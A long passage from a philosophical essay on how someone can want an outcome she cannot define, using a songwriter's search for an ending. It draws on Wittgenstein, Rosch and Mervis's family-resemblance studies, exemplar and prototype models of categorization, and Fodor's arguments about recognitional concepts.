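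Crane objects that the rule also leaves out how events come to fulfill a wish or an expectation. Suppose a man expects the postman to bring his mail. He doesn't know that the local parson has started working as a postman, so he is surprised when the parson arrives with the mail, but his expectation has still come true. Crane therefore distinguishes the content of the expectation, which is how the man thinks of what will happen, from its object, which is the event that fulfills it. The songwriter could likewise wish for the right ending without having any particular notes in mind, and be astonished by the notes that fulfill her wish. But those notes would have to fit something in her wish, as the parson fits the word "postman".

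Baumann nevertheless thinks Russell saw something that Wittgenstein missed. It would be odd to say, "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" The speaker might only mean that one apple won't fill him up, or that he would rather have a steak. But if he means that the apple would not be satisfying or worth choosing in any way, it would be irrational for him to go on wanting it. Baumann concludes that a rational person who believes she wants something also believes that getting it would satisfy her, at least to some degree. This only connects two of her beliefs, so what she gets may still disappoint her.

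"Satisfy" has to mean something fairly weak here, because a woman can want her grandchildren to live in a just society after her death, when she won't be around to feel anything. She only has to think it worth choosing. With this weaker meaning, Baumann's proposal helps explain why the songwriter should pay attention to her reactions even if they don't define her goal. She believes the right ending would satisfy her when she heard it, so if an ending doesn't, she has some reason to think that it is wrong or that she was mistaken about what she wanted.

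### The fish Fiona would throw back

Even people who can say what they want usually leave part of it out. Delia Graff Fara (2012), in *Specifying Desires*, gave the example of Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. A poisoned minnow is a fish, but catching one would not give Fiona what she wants, because she is after something edible and big enough for a meal. Fara argued that it is still true that she wants to catch a fish. The report is correct but less specific than the desire. (Fara writes of "satisfying" a desire where Baumann would write of fulfilling it.)

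Some philosophers don't share this intuition about Fiona, so Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, looked for evidence in how people are inclined to act. Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, so she leaves it there. People are generally disposed to do what they believe will get them what they want. If any milk would do, Millie would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, and she isn't. Grant and Phillips-Brown hold that she does want milk, even if someone objects that she only wants fresh milk, just as a man who lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, does live in Paris, even though he could be more specific.

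If they are right, the songwriter is less unusual than she seems. Fiona would also turn down a fish that belonged to a neighbor's pond, or one so rare that it was illegal to catch, though she probably thought of neither when she started fishing. She relies on noticing what is wrong with a fish when she sees it, rather than on a complete list of unacceptable fish, and what she would do with each one is evidence of what she wanted. But Fiona could usually explain why a particular fish won't do, while the songwriter can't explain what is wrong with most of her endings.

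### Three jobs for a "yes"

When the songwriter finally says yes to an ending, her acceptance could be related to her goal in at least three ways:

- **Actual acceptance:** her goal is whatever she would in fact accept.
- **Acceptance in good conditions:** her goal is whatever she would accept if she were judging well.
- **Evidence:** something else settles what her goal is, and her acceptance is a sign, which may be misleading, that she has reached it.

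The phone call from the record company doesn't have to count as a success on any of these views, as long as accepting an ending means more than giving up the search. A supporter of the actual-acceptance view then has to explain what she is doing when she accepts one. She seems to be judging that the notes are right. If "right" only means "what I accept", she is judging that she accepts them, and it is unclear what she could base that judgment on. The supporter can answer that accepting is just a kind of relief, as in the repaired version of Russell's theory.

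Now suppose that at two in the morning on Friday she plays eight notes, says "That's it," and goes to bed. After breakfast she plays them again and winces. According to the actual-acceptance view, she achieved her goal at two in the morning and woke up with a different one. People's goals do sometimes change. Griffin imagines setting out to do 75 push-ups and, worn out, settling for 50. But someone who does this knows that he has lowered his goal, whereas the songwriter thought she had met hers. In the morning she thinks that she was wrong about the notes, not that she used to want them.

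This is the difference between seeming to succeed and succeeding. At two in the morning, she may have felt the same as she would have about the right ending, so she can't tell from the feeling alone whether she had found it. On both of the other views, she could have been mistaken, either because she was too tired to judge well or because she had misleading evidence. Neither view makes the morning verdict automatically correct, since she could be in a bad mood at breakfast, but on both she can ask which verdict to trust.

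Goals that no one ever achieves are harder to account for. Griffin notes that many people have tried to make an elixir of life or a perpetual motion machine, and none of their efforts had any tendency to succeed, so it is hard to specify what they wanted using Russell's theory. Asking what they *would* accept helps, but an inventor might happily accept a machine with a battery hidden in its base. On the actual-acceptance view, the fake is what he wanted. Someone who counts only acceptance under good conditions can reply that he would reject the fake if he knew about the battery.

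But if the inventor knew everything relevant, he would reject every machine that anyone could build, and a well-informed alchemist would reject every elixir. Neither would accept anything, yet they plainly want different things. One could follow Schlick and ask what they would accept if the laws of nature were different.

This does not help with two songwriters who share the same unfinished song and would each reject all 430 million endings, even in the best conditions. One thinks the slow, falling endings come closest, and the other prefers the abrupt ones. They seem to be looking for different things, even though they would reject the same endings. If so, part of what each wants shows only in which rejected endings she prefers. This fits easily with the evidence view, but someone who defines what we want by what we would accept in good conditions would have to count comparisons as well.

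### Can anyone describe good conditions?

People often explain "red" as the color of things that look red to someone with normal eyesight in daylight. This is useful because we can describe daylight without knowing which things are red. Similarly, we would have to be able to describe the conditions in which the songwriter judges well without knowing which ending is right. If she needs to know the right ending before she can say when she is judging well, her judgment in those conditions can't be what makes that ending right. Russell had a similar problem with accidents, because he needed to know the goal to tell an interruption from a success.

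She could avoid the circle by listing the conditions before she hears another note. She could justify an in-tune piano and a good night's sleep without mentioning the right ending, because they also help her with tasks that other people can check, such as naming an interval or noticing a wrong note in a familiar tune. That list would be enough to reject the ending she accepted at two in the morning. But she would have to stick to it when the results surprised her. If she accepted an ending under perfect conditions, disliked the result, and then added an arbitrary condition to rule it out, she would be using her goal to choose the conditions.

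Other choices are harder to make in advance. A lullaby may be best judged by someone who is sleepy, so even being well rested is not always an advantage. She also has to decide how many times to listen. An ending that sounds wrong at first may grow on her, but after two hundred hearings almost any ending might start to sound inevitable. If repetition alone can settle her verdict, waiting for it to settle wouldn't help her tell whether the ending is right.

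Her judgment can also depend on what she knows. Suppose she is well rested and accepts an ending ten times out of ten, then her bandmate tells her it comes from a cat food commercial. She drops it at once. It had sounded inevitable because she had heard it hundreds of times. So good conditions should probably include some knowledge of where a tune comes from, but it is hard to say how much, because if she knew every melody ever written, she might find all 430 million endings stale.

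Philosophers who explain a person's well-being in terms of what she would desire have a similar problem. As Murphy (1999) describes them, many appeal to what she would desire in a setting optimal for desiring. They seem to agree that she would need to be well informed, but they disagree about the rest. Calling the setting "optimal" raises the question of what it is good for. If the answer is "desiring what is good for her", the explanation is circular. A reformer who wants a just society would face the same circularity if she proposed to ask only fair-minded people, because she would need some idea of justice to pick them out. Their values might also change as society did, which is a separate problem.

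We therefore seem able to describe good conditions well enough to exclude exhaustion, drugs and out-of-tune pianos, but not well enough to settle every case. If the songwriter's verdict depends on whether she listens ten times or twenty, and she has no reason to prefer either number, she cannot work out which verdict is mistaken by appealing to good conditions.

### What else could settle it?

The evidence view doesn't need a perfect list, but it does need an account of what her acceptance is evidence *of*. Sometimes that is easy to give. Suppose the songwriter improvised an ending on Sunday, forgot it, and has spent the week trying to get it back. She rejects dozens of attempts without being able to say what is wrong with them. She is looking for the ending she played on Sunday, so she might accept the wrong notes, and if her bandmate had left his phone recording that day, he could prove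 they were wrong.

This search could feel the same as searching for an ending she hasn't written yet. So she may be looking for a particular ending even if she can't define it. But her feeling that there is something definite to find is only weak evidence that there is, since she could feel that way with or without a Sunday performance to recover.

What the songwriter wants from a new ending might depend on a further purpose, just as Fiona rejects the minnow because she wants a fish for dinner. Perhaps the last line of the song is about forgiving someone, and the songwriter wants listeners to believe it. Their reactions would then show whether she had succeeded, and she could be wrong about how they would react. But she might still reject some endings that would convince every listener, in which case the purpose would explain only part of what she wants.

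Alternatively, the rest of the song may determine which ending is right. If every verse stops one note short of where the melody seems to be heading, an ending that gets there may be right for reasons another musician could also discover. But two good musicians might finish the same song differently without either making a mistake. That is fine if her goal allows several right endings, but not if she insists that only one will do and can't point to anything in the song that favors it.

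The content of the songwriter's desire might also come from all her judgments taken together. A writer can misspell a word by the standard of how she usually spells it. Similarly, the songwriter's yes at two in the morning could be a mistake because it conflicts with nearly everything else she accepts, rejects and later stands by. This explanation would not require a perfect list of good conditions or a fact about the song that is independent of her. Grant and Phillips-Brown make the more cautious claim that what people are disposed to do is evidence of what they want, without assuming that a desire is a disposition.

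This seems the most promising answer for someone who has no forgotten performance to recover and no further purpose to appeal to. It also explains how she could be wrong on one occasion without being wrong about everything. But it works only if her judgments follow some pattern, even one she can't describe. If they were random, no single yes could be inconsistent with the others, and her goal would have no content beyond the few criteria she has stated. Psychologists have looked for this kind of pattern in how people sort things into everyday categories, such as furniture and fruit, that they find surprisingly hard to define.

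## How do people recognize instances of a category without a definition?

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common. He told readers to look and see whether they share anything, rather than assume they must because they are all called games. Every likely feature is missing from some game. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it isn't competing with anyone. Many take skill, but some depend entirely on luck.

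Wittgenstein found a network of overlapping similarities, which he called *family resemblance*. Two sisters may have the same nose, one of them may walk like her brother, and the brother may have their father's temper, though no trait belongs to all four. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) reduces the idea to four items, AB, BC, CD and DE, in which each letter stands for a feature. Neighboring items share a feature, but AB and DE have nothing in common.

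If the endings the songwriter would accept are related in this way, her bandmate will never get her to name a feature that all of them share, but her judgments could still follow a pattern.

### Counting shared features

Rosch and Mervis tested whether everyday categories have this structure. They chose twenty members from each of six categories, ranging from obvious to doubtful. In furniture, for example, chairs were an obvious member, and telephones were a doubtful one that came last on the list. Other people had already rated each item's *typicality*, which is how good an example of its category people judge it to be.

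Four hundred psychology students then described the items, without being asked about typicality. Each student got one item from each category and had ninety seconds per item to list its features. Twenty students described each item. Two judges removed features that were plainly false, and if a feature listed for one item obviously applied to others, they added it to those too.

A feature scored one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance score was the sum of its features' scores. In the scheme above, B, C and D score 2 each, while A and E score 1 each. BC and CD therefore total 4, and AB and DE total 3. BC and CD are the most central members, even though no feature appears in every item.

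Rosch and Mervis ranked the twenty items by this score and by typicality, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Category | Correlation with typicality | Features common to the five most typical members | Features common to the five least typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
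| Vehicles | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

These are very high correlations for a psychology experiment, and they barely changed when Rosch and Mervis gave less weight to the most widely shared features. But in four of the six categories, the students listed only one feature that all twenty members had, and in the other two they listed none. These shared features were not much use as definitions. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of bread.

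When Rosch and Mervis explained this to people, many insisted that the members of each category *must* have a lot in common, even though every feature they named had a counterexample. The last two columns of the table may explain why. A person who hears "vehicle" probably thinks of cars, trucks and buses, which have a great deal in common, and not of elevators, skates and blimps. Rosch and Mervis thought this illusion might explain why people find it so reasonable to expect a definition. It may also have contributed to Socrates' assumption that all just people share a single character.

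High correlations in everyday categories don't show what causes what, since people had learned these categories before the study. Rosch and Mervis therefore also made up categories of letter strings, so that they could control which strings shared letters. People learned a string more easily, identified it faster and rated it as more typical if it shared more letters with strings in its own category and fewer with strings in the competing one.

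So people can judge according to a strong pattern that they cannot state and even misdescribe. The songwriter's judgments would need to follow this kind of pattern. But two features of the method limit what she can learn from it.

Rosch and Mervis began with lists of things that already belonged to each category, so their score predicts how people rank the members but not where the category stops. The tomato was on both the fruit list and the vegetable list. People disagree with one another about items near the edge, such as whether bookends are furniture, and McCloskey and Glucksberg found in *Natural categories* (1978) that people often disagree with their own earlier answers too.

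The score is also limited because it counts only features that people can write down. Rosch and Mervis granted that separate features may be "an analytic myth", because the thing a feature belongs to can change how people perceive it. This is a serious concern for melodies, since coming to rest on the home note might sound perfect after one phrase and lazy after another. A list that included only "ends on the home note" would not capture the difference.

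### A pattern no one had been shown

Psychologists can avoid lists of features by using patterns that are hard to describe. Posner and Keele (1968), in *On the genesis of abstract ideas*, trained people on patterns of dots. In experiments of this kind, researchers scatter dots at random, typically nine, and use the result as the *prototype* of a category. They make distorted versions by shifting each dot, a little for a mild distortion and further for a severe one. Participants see distortions of several prototypes, but never the prototypes themselves, and learn from feedback which distortions belong together.

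Posner and Keele found that, after the training, people classified a prototype more easily than control patterns from the same category. Later experiments with adults produced similar results. According to *On the acquisition of pattern encoding skills* (Diamond and Carey, 1990), adults classify the unseen prototype as reliably as the patterns they trained on, and do worse on new distortions.

This is encouraging for anyone who expects to recognize something she has never come across, because the participants had no definition and still did well with a pattern that was new to them. Hundreds of songs might likewise have given the songwriter a sense of where a melody like hers should go.

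But Posner and Keele had built each category around a prototype, so they could mark answers right or wrong, and this feedback pushed participants toward the prototype. Nobody has arranged the songwriter's rejected endings around a right one. The participants learned a structure that existed, so the experiment leaves open whether one exists whenever somebody feels that it does.

### Averages or memories?

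The obvious explanation of these results is that people average the distortions as they see them, forming a summary of the category's usual features, and then compare new cases with that summary. In this *prototype* theory, the unseen pattern is easy to classify because it matches the summary exactly.

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an alternative in 1978, which Robert Nosofsky developed further in the 1980s. In their *exemplar* theory, people remember individual cases and compare a new one with all of them, and nobody needs to store a summary. Nosofsky's version includes a formula for similarity:

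s = exp(−c·d)

Here d is the distance between two cases, meaning how much they differ, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Two identical cases have a similarity of 1, and c determines how fast similarity falls as distance increases. If c is 1, similarity is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and less than 0.01 at a distance of 5.

To predict whether someone will judge a new case good, one adds up its similarities to all the good examples the person remembers, and divides by its similarities to all the examples, good and bad:

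P(good) = S(good) / [S(good) + S(bad)]

Suppose c is 1 and the songwriter cares only about how high the last note is. She counts up from the home note in semitones, the step from one piano key to the next. In songs she knows, she loves endings at 1 and 2 and hates endings at 6 and 7. Her bandmate plays an ending at 3.

- The good examples are at distances of 2 and 1, so their similarities are 0.135 and 0.368, which add up to 0.503.
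- The bad examples are at distances of 3 and 4, so their similarities are 0.050 and 0.018, which add up to 0.068.
- The probability that she judges the new ending good is 0.503 / (0.503 + 0.068), or about 0.88.

At 4, halfway between the two groups, the probability is 0.5. The probabilities also depend on c. If c were 0.1, she would hear all these endings as fairly similar, and the probability at 3 would be only 0.55.

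The formula can account for the dot-pattern results without assuming that people average the patterns they see. Suppose someone has trained on four distortions, each at a distance of 1 from the prototype. Because the researchers moved the dots at random, two distortions usually differ more from each other than from the prototype, say by 1.4. If c is 1, the prototype's similarities to the four remembered patterns add up to 1.47. The total is 0.99 for a new distortion, which is farther from the remembered patterns, and 1.74 for a training pattern, which matches itself perfectly.

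It is therefore hard to tell which theory is right from the prototype's success alone. In some experiments people did better on the training patterns than on the prototype, which suggests that they remembered individual cases. The theories also make different predictions about categories whose good members are scattered. If the songwriter loved endings at 1 and 9 and hated one at 5, the average of her favorites would be the ending she hated. Prototype theory would predict that she couldn't tell good endings from bad. The exemplar formula gives a 0.88 probability that she would accept an ending at 2, because it is close to one she loves.

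People with uneven tastes may be following a pattern even though it has no single ideal case at its center.

The songwriter has dozens of bad examples for this song and no good ones. If she compared new endings only with those, S(good) in the formula would be zero, and so would the probability of her accepting any ending. To have any chance of accepting one, she needs to borrow good examples from other songs, and her judgments then depend on which of those songs she considers relevant.

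### Very sure about something very strange

Now suppose the bandmate plays a last note 20 semitones below the home note. Its distances from the good examples are 21 and 22, so its similarities to them add up to about 10⁻⁹. Its distances from the bad examples are 26 and 27, so its similarities to them add up to about 7 × 10⁻¹². Although the note is far from every ending she knows, it is about 148 times more similar to the good endings than to the bad ones, so the formula gives a probability of 0.99 that she will judge it good.

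That is higher than the 0.88 for the sensible ending at 3, and the same as the figure for the ending at 1, which she already loves. She would get the same figure for a note 20,000 semitones down, because once a note is to the left of all the examples, moving it further left reduces every similarity by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged.

This happens because the formula uses only the *relative* similarity of a case to the good and bad examples and ignores how similar it is to either. This makes some sense for predicting the results of an experiment in which people must answer "good" or "bad", but it is a very poor account of when someone is entitled to be confident. The songwriter's stated criteria would exclude the rumble because she can't sing it, but the formula doesn't exclude it.

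A simple repair is to add a small constant to the bottom of the fraction, for the possibility that the case belongs to neither group. If the constant is 0.01, the ending at 3 still gets 0.87, while the rumble gets about one in ten million. But the four examples don't determine how large the constant should be. If it is too small, she will confidently accept nonsense, and if it is too large, she will reject every ending that isn't close to one she already knows.

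### The best member may not exist

In both theories, people compare a new case with past ones, either individually or as an average. For many goals, though, the best outcome is nothing like the average of past outcomes.

In the 1980s the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that people create to achieve a goal, such as things to save from a burning house. Children, pets and family heirlooms have very little in common except that people would want to save them. Even so, people judge some members of such categories to be better examples than others, just as they do with fruit and furniture.

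In 1985 Barsalou compared several explanations of these judgments, for both ordinary categories and categories based on a goal. He looked at how similar a member was on average to the other members, how often people came across it as a member of the category, and how close it came to an *ideal*, the feature value that would best serve the category's purpose. According to *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000), average similarity had the largest influence on typicality in ordinary categories but none in goal-based ones, where members were more typical the closer they came to the ideal. The best example of clothes to wear in the snow was a down jacket, because it keeps people warmest, regardless of how similar it was to other members such as a scarf.

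In the category of foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, though *Ideals Aren't Always Typical* (Kittur, Holyoak and Hummel, 2006) points out that there may be no such food. Suppose a dieter knows three snacks, with 50, 100 and 150 calories. The snack closest to the average is the one with 100, but the dieter prefers the one with 50, and would prefer one with 20 if it existed.

People can judge how close something comes to a goal without having an example that meets it, and this is the feature of goals that a theory based on past cases is most likely to miss. People who want a just society may not agree on any example of one, but they may still be able to say that one society is closer to it than another, and that some possible society would be better than both. Similarly, two songwriters may reject every ending they hear but prefer different ones among the rejects. An ideal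 could explain how each songwriter can be looking for something in particular without having found it.

However, the dieter's ideal comes from his goal. Fewer calories are better because he wants to lose weight, and if he wanted to gain weight he would rank the same snacks in reverse. His sense of which food is a good example therefore can't be what gives his goal its content. Fiona also judged her fish by a goal, since she could explain why the minnow was no good by mentioning dinner. The songwriter has no purpose that fully accounts for her choices. If she has an ideal, she knows it only through the comparisons she makes, and those would have to be consistent enough to point in one direction.

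An ideal also needs limits on what it applies to. A stone has no calories, but people wouldn't consider it a good example of something to eat on a diet.

### Turkeys, oaks and octagons

Ideals also influence how people judge ordinary categories, especially when they have a use for the members. Lynch and colleagues asked 24 tree professionals from the Chicago area, including taxonomists, landscapers and parks maintenance workers, and 20 undergraduates to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 species was. The students favored familiar trees. The professionals favored very tall trees and marked down "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of care. Similarity to other trees did not determine either group's ratings.

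The professionals ranked white oak first. The eastern cottonwood, the tallest species on the list but also one of the weediest, came 29th. The students' favorite was the Amur maple, a small tree that the professionals ranked 46th out of 48.

Lynch and colleagues report that the anthropologist Scott Atran found a similar contrast with birds. American students thought the truest birds were small perching ones like sparrows, which are the most similar to other birds. The Itzaj Maya of Guatemala chose turkeys, which are less similar to other birds, and explained that the wild turkey is beautiful and has tasty meat.

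Rosch and Mervis tried to keep people from confusing what a thing is with how much they like it. Their instructions, which Lynch and colleagues reused, told people that they might prefer to own a Pekinese and still think a retriever was a "doggier" dog. Such confusion could explain the choices of the professionals and the Itzaj, but if the instructions worked, the tree professionals weren't simply naming their favorite trees, and their work had changed what a good example of a tree was to them. The songwriter's years of writing may have similarly changed what sounds right to her, so she and a casual listener could have heard all the same songs and still recognize different endings as right.

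Kittur and colleagues suspected that psychologists were wrong to treat "typical" and "good" as the same question. They taught 90 students to sort pictures of an octagon overlapping a square into two categories. For some students, the category depended on which shape was larger, and for others it depended on the shading. Each student practiced at least 200 times and continued until they got twelve in a row right.

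The students then chose between two pictures, with one group picking the "better example" of a category and the other picking the "more typical" one. In the most revealing pairs, both pictures belonged to the category, but one was like those from training and the other was more extreme than any the students had seen, with an octagon much larger than its square. Students asked for the better example strongly preferred the extreme picture. Those asked for the more typical one were split, though most individual students consistently picked either the extreme pictures or the familiar ones.

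The exemplar formula doesn't predict a preference for the extreme picture. In the example with the notes, it gave the same probability to the favorite ending at 1 and to everything below it. Students who chose the better example seem to have learned a direction as well as a set of cases, from the same training that taught other students what was usual. But a simple relation between two shapes is easy to extrapolate, and it is much harder to say what "more so" would mean for a melody.

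Whichever question they answered, the students almost always chose a picture that belonged to the category over one that didn't, even when the non-member was made up of familiar sizes or shades. Kittur and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether something is a member, and only then how good a member it is. If so, a dieter would rule out a stone as food before considering how good a diet food it is.

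### A better even number

If people decide what belongs to a category before they grade its members, their grades may reveal little about how they decided. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman made this point in 1983 in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*. They asked people to rate examples of concepts that everybody agrees have definitions, and people rated some even numbers as better examples of "even number" than others. The results were similar for odd numbers and plane geometric figures. Kittur and colleagues report that people also thought a mother was a better example of a female than a princess was.

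People can grade the members of a category as better or worse examples even when the category has a sharp definition and they know it. An even number, for instance, is a whole number that 2 divides without a remainder, and anyone who knows this can work out that 806 meets the definition just as fully as 4 does.

Graded judgments do not show that a category lacks a definition. Rosch and Mervis found that people rate some kinds of fruit and furniture as better examples than others, but people also rate even numbers this way, and even numbers have a definition. Tracing the ratings for fruit to shared features doesn't show that fruit lacks a definition either, because small even numbers may also share features that don't make them even, such as being easy to picture or useful for sharing things out.

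Rosch and Mervis's other evidence is that hardly any listed feature belonged to all the members of a category. This is a better reason to doubt that people use a definition of furniture, but it isn't conclusive. People listed only the features that came to mind in ninety seconds, and Rosch and Mervis allowed that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist could always invent a defining feature. Similarly, Wittgenstein's failure to find a feature common to all games doesn't prove that there is none.

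So the songwriter's sense that some endings come closer than others doesn't show whether "right" has a definition she hasn't found or no definition at all. Her sense may not even be about rightness. People might judge 4 to be a better even number than 806 merely because they see it more often, and an ending might likewise seem closer to her because it resembles the records she plays at home.

This would do no harm with even numbers, because arithmetic determines which numbers are even, however people rate them. The songwriter has nothing like arithmetic to determine which endings are right, so unless something else does, her ability to recognize them would have to. Some philosophers doubt that such an ability could give even an ordinary word its meaning, partly because prototypes don't combine the way word meanings do.

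## Can an ability to recognize instances give a concept its meaning?

A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but not a typical pet or a typical fish. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that cases like this refuted a family of theories according to which having the concept "dog" is at least partly a matter of being able to tell dogs from other things. His 1998 essay against them was called "There Are No Recognitional Concepts; Not Even RED". A *recognitional* concept is one that nobody can have without being able to recognize its instances, and "red" is the example most people would think of first.

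The songwriter can't define the right ending, so when someone asks what she means by it, the obvious answer is to appeal to her ability to recognize it. If Fodor was right about "red", that answer is doubtful, because his argument implies that no such ability is part of having any concept.

### The goldfish argument

Fodor's *Having Concepts* (2004) gives a short version of the argument, starting from the fact that people can think far more thoughts than anyone could have taught them one at a time. Somebody who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and somebody who knows what "purple" and "trombone" mean needs no lesson to understand "purple trombone". The usual explanation is *compositionality*, the principle that the meanings of a complex concept's parts, and the way they combine, determine its meaning. Fodor called this "not negotiable".

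He then asked how good at recognizing dogs a person has to be. She can't have to recognize every dog. Some dogs died long ago and left no trace, and there could be dogs so like cats that no human being could ever tell the difference. If the concept required getting all of these right, only God would have it. A reasonable theory can therefore require only that she recognize *good* instances, such as typical ones, under favorable conditions. The argument then goes roughly like this:

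1. Concepts combine, so anyone who has the concepts "pet" and "fish" can form the concept "pet fish".
2. If an ability is part of having a concept, it must combine in the same way, so that the abilities for the parts yield the ability for the whole.
3. The only recognitional ability that a theory could reasonably require is an ability to recognize good instances under favorable conditions.
4. Someone can have that ability for pets and for fish but lack it for pet fish.
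5. So the ability to recognize instances is no part of having a concept.

The goldfish example supports the fourth premise. A person can learn what a good pet looks like from dogs and cats, and what a good fish looks like from trout and cod, but this doesn't teach them what a good pet fish looks like. Prototypes have the same problem, since there is no obvious way to blend a typical pet with a typical fish and get a goldfish.

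Favorable conditions for recognizing things don't combine either. Fodor imagined a species called the Night-Flying Bluebird that sings a distinctive song after dark. People see blue best in daylight, but they have to look for night-fliers at night. The best way to identify the bird is to listen for its song, which a birdwatcher wouldn't learn to do from any amount of practice with blue things or night-fliers.

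### What "red apple" takes from "red"

The second premise is much easier to doubt. *The Fodorian Fallacy* (Recanati, 2002) quotes the 1998 essay's reasoning for it. If a person had to meet conditions A, B and C to have the concept "red", and conditions A, B, E, F and G to have the concept "red apple", then she could have "red apple" without meeting C, and so without having "red". That would be absurd, because "red" is part of "red apple".

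Recanati replies that this could never happen. "Red apple" contains "red", so anyone who has "red apple" also has "red" and must already meet every condition for having "red", including C. If C is the ability to recognize red things, she has that ability too. Recanati calls this *simple inheritance*, and it is enough to explain why people who can think about red apples can think about red things.

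Fodor's second premise also requires that she be able to recognize red *apples*, and that she get this ability from her ability to recognize red things. Recanati sees no reason to accept this, and gives the example of "water tank". Even if nobody can have the concept "water" without being able to recognize water in normal conditions, it doesn't follow that someone who understands "water tank" can recognize water tanks, which often look like any other tank. What "water" refers to still helps determine which things are water tanks. So the references of words can combine even if the abilities to recognize things don't, and Recanati thinks combining references is enough to explain how people understand new phrases.

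According to Recanati, Fodor also replied that without the strong principle, one can only stipulate that complex concepts inherit what is essential to their parts. But Recanati doesn't need to stipulate this, because it follows from the fact that complex concepts have parts.

The strong principle is also a problem for Fodor's own theory. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, quotes him as holding that the connection between a complex concept and its parts "goes in both directions", so that the complex concept has all of its parts' semantic properties and no others. On Fodor's theory, a person has the concept "dog" because, by a law of nature, dogs cause a certain symbol to occur in her mind. Jacob, following the philosopher Paul Horwich, points out that no one's mind has ever been connected to blue dogs in this way, because there aren't any. Yet people can think about blue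 dogs. By Fodor's reasoning, then, a lawful connection to dogs can't be part of having the concept "dog" either. Since that reasoning would refute his own theory along with everyone else's, the principle is probably too strong.

Dahlgrün (2010), in *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions*, argues that Fodor's attacks on recognitional concepts rest on fallacies, but that the notion he attacked does not correspond to any sensible theory of concepts and philosophers should abandon it. In particular, Dahlgrün thinks it has little to do with the old empiricist idea that concepts have a basis in perception.

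A woman who learned "red" by looking at fire engines and then lost her sight can no longer recognize red things, but she can still wonder whether her neighbor's new car is red. Similarly, the songwriter might lose her hearing and still want the right ending. So the ability to recognize instances might help give a concept its content without being needed to keep the concept.

### A city both just and lively

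Even if Fodor was wrong about concepts, he was right that someone who can recognize instances of two concepts separately can't always recognize instances of both together. This affects anyone whose goal has several parts. Suppose a mayor wants her city to be both just and lively. She grew up in a quiet town where the schools, courts and police treated everyone alike, and she once spent a summer in a port where the streets were full late at night and the police took bribes. She easily recognizes the town as just and the port as lively. But neither is much like the city she wants, so she may not recognize that city when she sees it.

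The conditions for judging the two qualities also differ. A visitor can tell in one Saturday night whether a city is lively, but to tell whether it is just, she might have to read a year of court records and talk to people who have been evicted.

The mayor could deal with this by checking for each quality separately and accepting only a city that has both. This works well for many goals. A person who can't recognize a good pet fish at a glance can still see that it is a fish and ask whether someone keeps it as a pet. It works less well if the mayor can judge only good instances of each quality. Imagine a city where workshops and choirs fill the streets at noon, but which is silent by nine at night. It divides its housing by a kind of lottery she has never seen elsewhere. She might be unable to say whether this city is lively or whether it is just, even though her judgment was excellent on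 the cases she learned from.

She can use Recanati's point about reference. If something determines which cities are just, and something determines which are lively, then together they determine which cities are both. So her goal could have definite content even if she wouldn't recognize a city that achieved it. But if nothing determines whether the housing lottery is just, adding the requirement that the city be lively won't determine it either.

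This assumes that "both just and lively" means only that the city has each quality. The mayor might turn down a city with honest courts on one bank of the river and all the music on the other, because she wanted the two to be connected. Then she also has an unstated idea of how the qualities should combine.

The songwriter's goal is like this too. A small elephant is not a small thing, and people understand the phrase because they know how "small" depends on the word that follows it. "Right" depends even more on what follows it, since the right last note for one song could ruin another. The songwriter has a good ear for endings in other people's songs and knows her own song well, but that doesn't guarantee she can recognize the right ending for it. She may have to learn to do so by trying endings, much as the birdwatcher has to learn the bluebird's song by going out at night.

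So the goldfish argument leaves open the possibility that recognition gives a simple concept its content. But it does give the songwriter a reason to be less confident that being able to recognize the parts of a combination will let her recognize the combination.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

Fodor had another argument, which doesn't depend on how concepts combine. If all dogs barked and nothing else did, a man who had the concept "barker" but not "dog" could sort dogs from everything else without mistakes. To find out which concept he was using, one would have to ask how he would sort a dog that didn't bark, or something that barked but wasn't a dog.

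Even sorting every possible case correctly does not always show which concept a person has. Every possible triangle is a closed figure with three sides, and every closed figure with three sides is a triangle, so no case could distinguish someone who sorts by angles from someone who sorts by sides. Fodor thought that a person could have one of these concepts without the other. He concluded that sorting shows someone has a concept only if she sorts *according to that concept*, which does not explain what having the concept is, because she must already have it to sort by it.

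The triangles cause no difficulty for goals. A carpenter who wants a triangular shelf and one who wants a three-sided shelf would accept exactly the same shelves, so their goals have the same content in the sense that matters here. The barking dogs are a real problem, though. Two songwriters might reject the same sixty endings, one because they sound glib and the other because they remind her of her ex-husband's band. We couldn't tell from those sixty verdicts that the songwriters want different things, but they would disagree about a glib ending that sounded nothing like the band. So what each wants depends on how she would judge endings she hasn't heard.

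### From a hundred endings to the next one

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that nobody could apply a concept to new cases unless the cases had something in common. They were arguing against *moral particularism*, the view that morality does not consist of general principles. Some particularists hold that right acts share no pattern that can be described without moral words. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012), Tsu calls this the claim that the moral is "shapeless", defends it, and sets out the opposing argument in detail.

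Jackson, Pettit and Smith observe that people learn words such as "game" and "right" from a limited number of examples. After enough examples, people can say whether a new activity is a game, or that it is a borderline case. The three philosophers think the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern and that learners have picked it up. The pattern may be enormously complicated, and people can learn it even if nobody can put it into words. It can also include alternatives. If some games share feature F1, others F2 and others F3, then all of them have the feature "F1 or F2 or F3", so games do have something in common, contrary to what Wittgenstein said.

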